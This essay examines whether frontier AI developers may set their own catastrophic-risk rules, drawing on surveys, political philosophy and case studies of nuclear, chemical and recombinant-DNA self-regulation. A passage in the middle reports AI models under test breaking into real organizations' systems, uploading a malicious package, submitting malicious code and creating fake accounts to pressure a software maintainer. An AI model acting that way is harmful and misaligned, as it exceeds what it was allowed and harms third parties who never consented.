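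The reply therefore works best where caution means slower progress for everyone, because insiders face much the same choice as the public. It works badly where only the company would lose money or its lead over rivals by being cautious. Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, which Jones told Gilson is far more than anyone spends now. The result depends heavily on guesses about the size of the risk and whether spending can reduce it. In about a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend was zero.

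What developers believe about their rivals weakens the reply further. Jones described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, the same trap herders face on an open pasture. A company reasons that it should stay in the race because slowing down won't change what happens and the company may be safer than its rivals. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Musk has indicated that he joined because he believed the race would happen without him.

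Suppose rivals create a 10% risk of extinction whatever one company does, and the company adds half a percentage point by joining them. If each point of risk is valued at $100,000 per person, joining costs each of its staff the equivalent of $50,000, and shares in a successful AI company could easily be worth more than that. If the staff think their company is safer than the one it would displace, they may conclude that joining saves lives.

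A member of the public who held the same beliefs as developers might well agree with them, so this part of the problem does not come from excluding the public. Giving the public a say in one company's rules would not remove it either, since the company's rivals would still be there. But these beliefs are convenient for people who profit from racing, and an outsider would have less reason to accept them without good evidence.

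### The risk that the public and experts would accept

In a survey of 933 Australians, half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

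Respondents would accept much less risk than Jones's model justifies. For 20 extra years added to a 100-year life, with no faster growth, the model justifies a risk of about 8.5% when γ is 2 or 3. People may be reluctant to gamble with their children or with humanity as a whole, which a calculation about personal consumption and lifespan does not capture. They may also distrust the offer, or answer a strange hypothetical question without thinking much about the difference between 1% and 8%.

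The figure of 4,000 in Noetel's title compares how safe Australians want AI to be, which for 94% of them is at least as safe as commercial aviation, with how dangerous experts think it is. It does not measure a difference in the risks the two groups would accept, since an expert who puts the risk at 10% may find that just as unacceptable as the public does.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing attitudes in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate possible AI developments for risk, benefit and overall value. The experts expected less risk and more benefit than the public did. They also gave benefits about 3.2 times as much weight as risks in their overall judgements, while the public gave benefits about twice as much. So even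 if both groups agreed on the size of the risks and benefits, the experts would probably approve of some developments that the public would reject.

The survey is decent evidence of a difference in attitude, but only indirect evidence about frontier developers. The experts were academics, and a typical respondent had five years' experience with AI. The 71 developments included both AI becoming humorous and AI destroying humanity. Nobody had to state the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept.

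Voters who say they would refuse a 1% risk may still put little pressure on anyone to reduce it. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### Who is exposed and who is responsible

Nobody can measure φ for a catastrophe that has not happened, but AI developers have already caused small harms to outsiders. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public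 software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models also got into real companies' systems during tests.

Anthropic made a mistake while testing what its models could do, and some of the harm fell on organizations that had never agreed to the test. The developers also bore some of the loss, through embarrassment and investigations. They could pay for these harms in full, but they could not do so for a catastrophe.

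Public bodies can impose the same kind of risk. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access enabled and the model's cyber safeguards disabled. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The maintainer had no more say in this test than the other victims had in theirs, even though a government tester answers to the public in a way that a company does not.

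*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of expert opinion on who is exposed. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks and weapons. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

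The experts also rated each group's vulnerability to the risks and its responsibility for dealing with them, on scales from 1 to 5. These were the typical median ratings:

| Group | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders, such as consumers and the wider public | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Developers scored fairly high on vulnerability because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, while the public faces the harms themselves. Governments and regulators shared the highest level of responsibility with developers. One expert argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so making them responsible would misplace the blame.

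These ratings support the idea that φ is well below 1, but they cannot give its value, because a 4 on this scale does not mean four-fifths of the loss and the ratings cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues also caution that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America. The panel agreed most on who is highly vulnerable and who is primarily responsible, the ratings that matter most here.

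Saeri and colleagues point out that this kind of gap is normal. The public is most vulnerable to plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing them. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and public expectations of very low risk help compensate for it. The researchers judged such mechanisms to be new or missing for AI. Aviation does not rely on the "die too" argument either, although pilots fly with their passengers. But passengers do not write the maintenance rules, so the comparison supports outside pressure on developers more clearly than it supports giving everyone at risk a vote.

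## Whether bearing a risk gives a right to help set the rules

Nobody can opt out of living alongside dangerous AI the way a passenger who distrusts an airline can refuse to fly. People who object to excluding outsiders from developers' rule-making may think that it makes the rules less safe, or that it wrongs the people left out, however good the rules are. A surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking her wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. If imposing a catastrophic risk wrongs people in the same way, even a very careful developer owes the outsiders who bear that risk a say in the rules.

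### Who would get a say

One argument for giving people who bear a risk a say in the rules is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a billionaire in a Neal Stephenson novel who cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from Texas. The project gives some places a milder climate and others worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to influence it. Frontier AI developers put outsiders in a similar position.

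The principle is hard to apply because a decision's content determines whom it affects, but the voters must be chosen before the decision is made. Releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects the victims, while withholding it affects patients whom it might have helped. The political theorist Robert Goodin drew a radical conclusion from this problem in a 2007 article, which Lagerspetz (2015) examines in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Both groups have something at stake, so the principle must cover everyone whom any of the options could affect. The options also depend on the agenda, since the company could spend the same money on something else and different people would gain or lose. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) therefore gives a vote to everyone whom "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" would probably affect, which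 in principle means that everyone in the world would vote on everything.

Goodin accepts this result. He argues that people with nothing at stake do no harm by voting, because they will vote randomly and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote out of prejudice or a wish to meddle, so a million unaffected voters could overrule a thousand affected ones. Goodin also concedes that a single world democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have so little empathy for distant strangers. In that case the world needs smaller electorates, and Lagerspetz points out that the principle no longer helps draw their boundaries.

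That problem matters less for a model that could cause human extinction, because such a model endangers everyone, wherever the boundaries lie. A bigger problem is that Goodin's argument also implies that everyone in the world should have a vote on a bakery's opening hours, so it does not explain what is special about a dangerous model.

The all-subjected principle is much narrower, since it gives a claim to a say in a decision only to the people whom the decision binds. Olympe de Gouges appealed to it during the French Revolution when she argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. A frontier safety framework binds a developer's staff, and perhaps customers who must accept the company's terms, but it does not order a farmer in Kenya to do anything. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin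 points out that the principle can also apply across borders, because states now apply laws against terrorism and counterfeiting to foreigners abroad. That might give foreigners a vote on some American laws, but not on a company's safety rules.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey understand as human flourishing and not just money. Feeling strongly about a decision does not by itself give someone a stake, and under the proposal people with no stake get no power.

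They also show how such a vote could work. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that counts each gain for less the better off that person already is. In a choice between x and y, the person's vote has a weight of

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the higher total of f(I) across the population wins, because each side's weighted votes add up to what it stands to gain. Suppose that releasing a model would benefit 90 people by one unit each and harm ten people by 20 units each. An ordinary vote would favour release by 90 to 10, while a weighted vote would reject it by 200 to 90.

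As a rough illustration, suppose a frontier developer's release adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction and makes each of its 5,000 staff $2 million richer. If a life is worth $10 million, each outsider has a stake of $10,000. With votes weighted by stake, each staff member would have about 200 times as much weight as an outsider, but the world's eight billion outsiders would together have about 8,000 times as much as the staff. If the danger were instead a 1% chance of a million deaths, outsiders would still have ten times the staff's combined weight. The staff would have more weight only if expected deaths were below about 1,000.

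These sums probably exaggerate the staff's stake, because an extra $2 million does less for someone who is already rich. They also leave out what outsiders might gain. Outsiders who expected the model to cure diseases might well vote for release.

| Principle | Say over releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe | Say over a bakery's opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected, on Goodin's reading | Everyone | Everyone |
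| All-subjected | The developer's staff, perhaps its customers | The bakery's staff |
| Proportional to stake | Everyone, with outsiders holding most of the power | Mainly the owner, staff and customers |

The answers are similar for a decision to train a model without releasing it. Outsiders may bear less risk, because fewer people can misuse the model, but they also gain less from it. They still bear some risk. For example, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

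### Rejected suitors and people at risk

All this assumes that people with a stake in a decision have a claim to a say in it. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a counterexample. Four men propose to a woman, and her choice will deeply affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Nozick adds two more cases. The conductor Arturo Toscanini wants to retire, which would leave his orchestra's musicians without their well-paid jobs, and someone who has lent out a bus for a year wants it back from people who have come to depend on it. The bus owner should perhaps consider the borrowers' needs, but the decision is still the owner's. By the same reasoning, customers have no right to vote on whether a developer withdraws a model they rely on.

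The example is also a problem for the view that people should have a say in proportion to their stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that the woman has far more at stake in her own marriage than any suitor does. But they hold that anyone with a stake should have some power, and giving the suitors even a tiny vote seems wrong. Who should have a say therefore depends partly on who already had the right to decide.

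But a risk of death is different under Nozick's own theory, which separates ways of affecting people that are within one's rights, such as turning down a proposal, from ways that violate their rights, such as killing them or chopping off an arm. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic loses a life that was already hers, while the rejected suitor never had a claim to the marriage he hoped for. A developer's right to run its own business does not include a right to kill people, so the suitors are a poor precedent for a decision that might kill people.

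A patient might also die because a developer held back a model that would have found a cure. She loses as much as the pandemic victim, but her illness kills her, not the developer, and on Nozick's view the company owed her nothing. Many people would disagree, especially if the company could have helped her with little sacrifice. But most would probably still see a moral difference between killing a stranger and failing to save one. That difference gives people whom a release endangers a stronger claim against the developer than people who hope to benefit from it. Goodin's principle, however, gives both groups the same vote.

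Nozick's distinction does not directly support a public vote, however. If each person has a right not to be killed, her neighbours cannot vote it away. She would seem to have a veto, which is much more power than one vote in eight billion. But a developer that releases a risky model may never kill anyone, so a veto over the release would depend on whether the right not to be killed also protects people from a small chance of being killed.

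### When people may impose a risk

Many philosophers accept a right against being put at risk, as Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, but the right is notoriously hard to define. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, shows why it cannot be absolute. Driving through a town slightly raises its residents' chance of dying in an accident, so a ban on imposing risk without consent would forbid driving unless every resident actually agreed to it. Residents could veto one another's cars and coal fires, which would create what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates".

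A theory on which stealing a single penny violates someone's rights has no threshold for small harms, and Hansson sees no principled way to repair it by ignoring risks below a certain probability. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that only some risks require consent, and that a person who imposes a risk must sometimes compensate those it harms. Compensation is of little use in a catastrophe, because the victims may be dead and the developer bankrupt.

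Weighing total benefits against total risks avoids the stalemate but can be very unfair to individuals. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death each. Venting would kill ten people on average, so sending the repairman carries the lower total risk. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to sacrifice him.

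Hansson then looks for a rule between these extremes. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it would still ban most driving, since a stranger's trip is no use to her. But drivers exchange risks, each accepting some danger from the others in return for being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, someone may live near a factory whose products she never buys, but use goods from another factory that endangers somebody else. Such an exchange might still leave manual workers with most of the danger and little of the benefit. Hansson therefore allows people to impose a risk on someone only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

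Frontier AI could meet this standard. If it brought cheap medicine to people who had never used a model, they might gain more than they risked. But the exchange is much less mutual than on the roads, because a few companies impose the risk on billions of people who impose nothing comparable in return. And drivers may endanger others only within speed limits and licensing rules that public authorities set. So driving, the usual example of permissible risk, is a poor argument for letting developers write their own rules.

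Hansson's rule requires a fair share of the benefits but not a vote. It would let developers release an AI system without asking anyone if the release clearly made everyone better off and shared the gains fairly. But people disagree about how much risk a given benefit is worth. In Jones's model, for example, the highest chance of extinction worth accepting depends heavily on a person's risk aversion.

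Contractualists, who judge rules by whether everyone could agree to them, run into the same disagreement. They usually ask what people would accept under ideal conditions, because actual unanimous consent is out of reach. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in rational discussion. Lagerspetz points out that this test does not require anyone to actually take part. A developer could therefore try to work out by itself what everyone would accept. But Hansson argues that contract theorists have not shown that people with different attitudes to risk would agree on which risks to allow. If reasoning alone cannot settle the acceptable level of risk, somebody has to choose it. A developer that chooses privately substitutes its own attitude to risk for everyone else's. This seems the best reason to think that exclusion wrongs outsiders,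 and it applies even if the developer is honest and competent.

### Objections to a public say

Most people know far less about AI than developers do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that technical experts can judge whether a safeguard will work, but may not understand other people's interests or want to advance them. Experts should therefore influence the decision by persuading voters, not by having extra votes. This reply is convincing about how much risk to accept but less so about how large the risk is, since a voter who badly misjudges the danger may vote against her own interests. But she may be right to distrust the experts. Hansson observes that a layperson can rationally count the chance that experts are mistaken as part of the risk, and developers do make mistakes, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

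Giving the public a say could also lead to paralysis if every person had a veto. No developer could ever release a powerful model, and people who need its benefits would suffer. Instead, a majority could decide, or an elected body could set a limit on risk. Fung and Gray also describe weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a requirement that decision-makers review how their choices affect others. Accepting these arrangements means accepting that some people will face a risk they voted against, as they already do on the roads.

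One objection is that the public may already have a say through the governments it elects. This is a serious objection in the United States, where the leading developers are based. If elected representatives understand the danger and choose to leave most of the rules to companies, American voters have had a say, even if the choice was bad. California's legislature went further by passing SB 53. But foreigners can't vote out federal or California politicians. The political scientist Robert Dahl recalled a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

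Even if the benefits of AI outweigh the risk, that does not show that a developer may decide for the public, though it may be a good reason for the public to vote for a release. A large total benefit can still leave some people worse off, as when a factory's neighbours breathe its fumes while the profits go elsewhere. Hansson adds that the usual case for maximising the average outcome depends on luck evening out over many decisions. Seat-belt rules cover so many accidents that the average is a good guide to how many people will die. Extinction can happen only once, so later good luck could not make up for it.

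### A rating of developers' legitimacy

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used political theory to assess six ways of governing AI or models for doing so, including US oversight of sentencing software, the EU's AI Act and developers' voluntary commitments. Rost rated each as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions. The voluntary commitments failed on four, including legitimacy. No democratic body authorised them, and companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results.

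The facts are mostly right, but the verdict on legitimacy depends heavily on the scoring criteria. Rost first asks whether an arrangement's decisions are justified publicly in terms that "those subject to them could reasonably accept". Developers do publish reasons, for example in Anthropic's risk reports, so "strained" would be a defensible rating on that question alone. But Rost's criteria for "failing" refer to private actors who exercise "quasi-governmental authority" without democratic authorisation or accountability to "affected populations". This shifts the test from the people the rules bind to the people they affect, and in AI these are very different groups.

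Rost also needs to show that developers have something like a government's authority, since nobody expects voters to authorise an ordinary business. Rost points to the scale of developers' impact on the public, but Nozick's example of the suitors shows that impact alone is not enough. The argument would be stronger if it added the premise that nobody may expose the public to a serious risk of death under rules they set themselves. The comparison with driving supports that premise.

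The standard is also demanding. Rost calls the EU's AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world but rates its legitimacy as "strained", just one step above "failing", partly because the Act leaves important standards to technical bodies. International nuclear inspections and US regulation of medical devices scored higher, at "adequate", and nothing scored "strong".

Rost's "failing" rating for non-domination is more convincing. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it has unchecked power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's life. A company can have this power even if it uses it carefully, so the complaint does not depend on the rules being bad. The complaint also distinguishes outside risk-bearers from the suitors, because a woman who turns down a proposal does not interfere in anyone's life. The remedy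 is an effective way to challenge the company's decisions, which a regulator or a court could provide without a worldwide vote.

Rost designed the framework, was the only rater and directs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI. Rost acknowledges that other analysts might score the cases differently, and that the ratings could be poor because the commitments are voluntary, not because the models are so capable. The "failing" mark for accountability rests on the claim that no outside body can impose consequences. That mark looks too harsh now that California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, although the fines give outsiders no part in writing those frameworks.

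## Whether exclusion alone makes self-governance fail

A developer that decides alone how much danger the public must live with may wrong the public even if its rules turn out to be excellent. Whether shutting people out also makes the rules less safe is a separate complaint, and it needs different evidence. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Rule-makers guard mainly against losses they bear themselves.
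2. Most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.
3. Those people have no part in making the rules.
4. Nothing else makes their loss count with the rule-makers.

If all four are true, the rules will allow too much risk.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise. A demolition contractor might live in another town and care mainly about her own money, while her work endangers neighbours who did not write her safety manual. The first three premises are true of her, but she may still be very careful, because an inspector will close the site if she skips a step.

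The inspector's threat can work even if the contractor could never pay for a flattened street, as long as the penalty would cost her more than the precautions. In the invented example, a developer that bears 10% of a $10 trillion loss gains $2.8 billion by spending too little on safety. A penalty of slightly more than $2.8 billion, if it were certain, would make full care the developer's cheapest option, although the catastrophe would cost over three thousand times as much. If inspectors caught only half of all lapses, the penalty would have to be twice as large. Such penalties can work even though no company can pay for a catastrophe, but only if somebody recognises unsafe conduct before the disaster happens.

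The fourth premise can also be partly true. If developers give outsiders' losses some weight but not full weight, their rules will still be somewhat too lax. The same is probably true in most industries, and few people would say that self-governance has failed in all of them. The argument shows a serious failure only if developers give outsiders' losses very little weight.

The second premise holds for most catastrophes, though extinction would kill the developers too. The third is close to true. Californians have influenced developers' rules through SB 53, and Anthropic consults its trust, but almost everyone else at risk has no part in writing those rules. The first and fourth premises are much more doubtful.

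### Whether rule-makers care only about their own losses

People often protect strangers for reasons that have nothing to do with money. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, an instructor there, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. No law required Berg to stop, but he consulted other scientists and called off the experiment early in 1972, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010).

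Professional norms and the concerns of a junior member of the laboratory evidently affected Berg. Similar motives exist in AI companies. Some founders and employees say they joined the field because they feared the technology, and Amodei has asked for legislation that would constrain Anthropic. The pauses of 2026 would be hard to explain if nobody at these companies cared about outsiders.

However, norms depend on training. The microbiologist Norton Zinder recalled that most early researchers in Berg's field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection. The warnings came from people trained in a neighbouring discipline. AI developers also come from a field with little tradition of handling lethal hazards, so even those with good intentions may not know what to do.

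Berg's case also involved some self-interest. Peterson notes that people working in the laboratories would be exposed to any hazard first. Acting on conscience also doesn't always mean being cautious. A founder who sincerely believes that AI will cure most diseases may accept a higher chance of catastrophe than the public would, for the public's own good.

The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about individuals. It is more plausible for organisations under commercial pressure, because the people who care most still have to persuade colleagues who care about revenue or staying ahead. Anthropic's 2026 decision to stop promising a unilateral pause shows that competition can weaken a commitment even at a company that worries about catastrophe. How well outsiders fare then depends largely on what else pushes the company towards caution.

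### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. It began with a budget of $11 million a year and plans to write safety criteria, train operators and inspect every member's plant annually, according to *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, a Reason magazine article from the institute's early days. People who lived near the plants had no vote in it. If excluding them were enough to make self-governance fail, we would expect INPO to have been lenient with its members.

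Joseph Rees, a political scientist, concluded that self-governance succeeded in the American nuclear power industry. His *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, describes an extraordinary change in how American plants were run. Several pressures together produced that change.

INPO sent experienced plant operators, who knew where problems were easy to miss, to inspect other companies' plants. The companies risked little by being open with these inspectors, because most companies sold electricity in separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect.

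The nuclear companies also shared a reputation. After Three Mile Island, an accident at the worst-run plant in the country could have turned the public against all the others, so well-run companies had good reason to care about badly run ones. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, points out that federal liability law also made the companies insurers of one another. INPO membership was voluntary in theory, but a plant that didn't belong would have found it nearly impossible to buy insurance.

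Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The business scholars King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO twice showed the NRC INPO's assessment of a member. The NRC could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Devanney gives most of the credit to the insurance arrangements and has a low opinion of the commission's own inspectors. King and Lenox put more weight on the threat of enforcement. The record can't show which mattered most, because all these pressures acted on the same plants at the same time.

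The safety record is also less decisive than it looks. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, over more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation, compared with very roughly 500 before the accident. But if the risk had never changed, a single accident would still have had about a one-in-ten chance of happening in that early period. Reliability offers some further evidence that plants became safer. The average American reactor produced about 56% of its maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because plants broke down less. But reliable plants also earn more, so the owners had their own reason to want this improvement.

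Rees's favourable verdict is probably right, but it does not show that an industry can protect people who have no representation anywhere. The public was outside INPO, but the NRC is a public body that writes binding rules, and Congress oversees it. The witnesses in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 105-918* included INPO's chairman, an NRC commissioner and a safety engineer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which criticises the industry. So outsiders had someone acting for them, even though they had no vote in INPO. INPO is strong evidence that self-governance can work without public participation, as long as a public authority closely oversees the industry.

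### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

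The programme contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. One of its codes encouraged companies to listen to the communities around their plants. But the rules specified practices rather than results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without saying how large they had to be, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

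King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry.

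Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but members were improving no faster than they had before the programme began, while non-members had sped up.

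Companies choose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect hard to measure. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, and more effective if firms that were about to clean up anyway join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001.

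Their main method was to look for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, including its plant in Louisiana. But that pressure should not directly change how much the Louisiana plant pollutes. Comparing plants whose membership differs for this kind of reason is closer to a fair test of the programme. The method fails if cleaner technology developed in New Jersey spreads to Louisiana, though the researchers ran statistical checks for such problems.

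Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the work, with a somewhat smaller sample, they found no reduction on average, and only some of their tests showed an increase of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size. They concluded in every version that the programme did not reduce members' pollution.

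Membership appears to have reduced accidents among 2,963 plants in the same period. The estimated reduction is about three accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69%, by one method, but only 0.66 per 100 plants by another. If these results are right, the same programme reduced accidents while members' routine pollution stayed the same or got worse.

The first premise is a plausible explanation. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and makes the news, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on people downwind. This makes it harder to apply the pollution results directly to AI, since an AI catastrophe would be more like an accident than like routine emissions. But most chemical accidents are small enough that the company bears a large part of the loss, while outsiders would suffer nearly all of the loss in the worst AI catastrophes.

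King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care was protecting the wrong thing, the chemical industry's reputation. Fishers who take too many fish run out of fish, but chemical companies that pollute a river damage what King and Lenox call a "reputational" commons, which a trade association can defend by changing what the public believes. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did less damage to other chemical companies after the industry created its new institution. That helped the companies, but it could weaken the pressure on them to watch one another.

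The programme later changed, partly because outsiders had measured it. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in its reform, and third-party certification became mandatory in 2005. But Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no statistically significant average effect of certification on accidents at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. Certification may do little to reduce accidents if it mainly confirms that a company has the right procedures on paper.

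### Gene splicing, Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

Berg's cancelled experiment was the start of a larger dispute. By 1973 scientists had found easier ways of joining DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. They feared that a modified bacterium might spread cancer or some new disease. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments until they knew more, and leading laboratories did so.

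In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how recombinant DNA work could resume. Berg chose whom to invite. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the participants as the elite of molecular biology. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers gave talks. Nobody represented the public or the technicians who would handle the bacteria. An open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, warned the meeting that decisions "must not be made without public participation". The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

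They still wrote fairly strict rules. The organisers had asked speakers to focus more on hazards than benefits. One working group put experiments that used random pieces of mammalian DNA in its highest risk class, which dismayed scientists who would now need scarce high-security laboratories. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted the idea of using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped. On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the final statement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted it the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

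This is the best evidence against the first premise, because the scientists delayed work that could have made their careers. They also had selfish reasons for caution. On the evening before the vote, the lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident and predicted that the government would step in. Fredrickson writes that these warnings strengthened the scientists' determination to show that they could finish the job themselves. The threat of outside control made the scientists give more weight to the public's safety, even though the public was not present.

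Exclusion also left gaps in what the group knew. When Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. A French participant later regretted the absence of ecologists. Choosing a wider range of experts could have filled these gaps without a public vote.

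Lay people joined in the following year. Harvard planned to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment. The city council held hearings before overflowing crowds and voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and later extended the moratorium by three months.

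In a City of Cambridge (1976) memo, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose the board's members. He rejected a board of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of biologists because they disagreed about the danger and almost all had settled views. He worried, too, about scientists with "a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation". The members he chose included a structural engineer, a nurse, a former mayor and a nun who worked with a local hospital. Not all of them were amateurs, since one was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and the city's health commissioner chaired the board. The board could hire consultants and request reports from Harvard and MIT, but it could only give advice.

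The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. Cambridge required, for example, that the committees overseeing the work include laboratory technicians and that workers receive safety training. The council enacted nearly all of the recommendations, and Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the research survived. Even the mayor who had led the opposition voted in favour. Cambridge Day calls the law the first local one in the country to regulate genetic experiments, and says the episode led to the city's biotechnology boom.

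Including outsiders delayed some experiments by about half a year, changed the rules modestly and gave them legal force. It did not produce the panic or permanent ban that scientists feared. Perhaps the most significant change was that technicians gained a place on the committees, because they were the people most likely to catch an infection and the Asilomar conference had left them out. But one city's board had six months to consider a single type of laboratory. A body overseeing frontier AI would have far more to learn, and its subject would keep changing.

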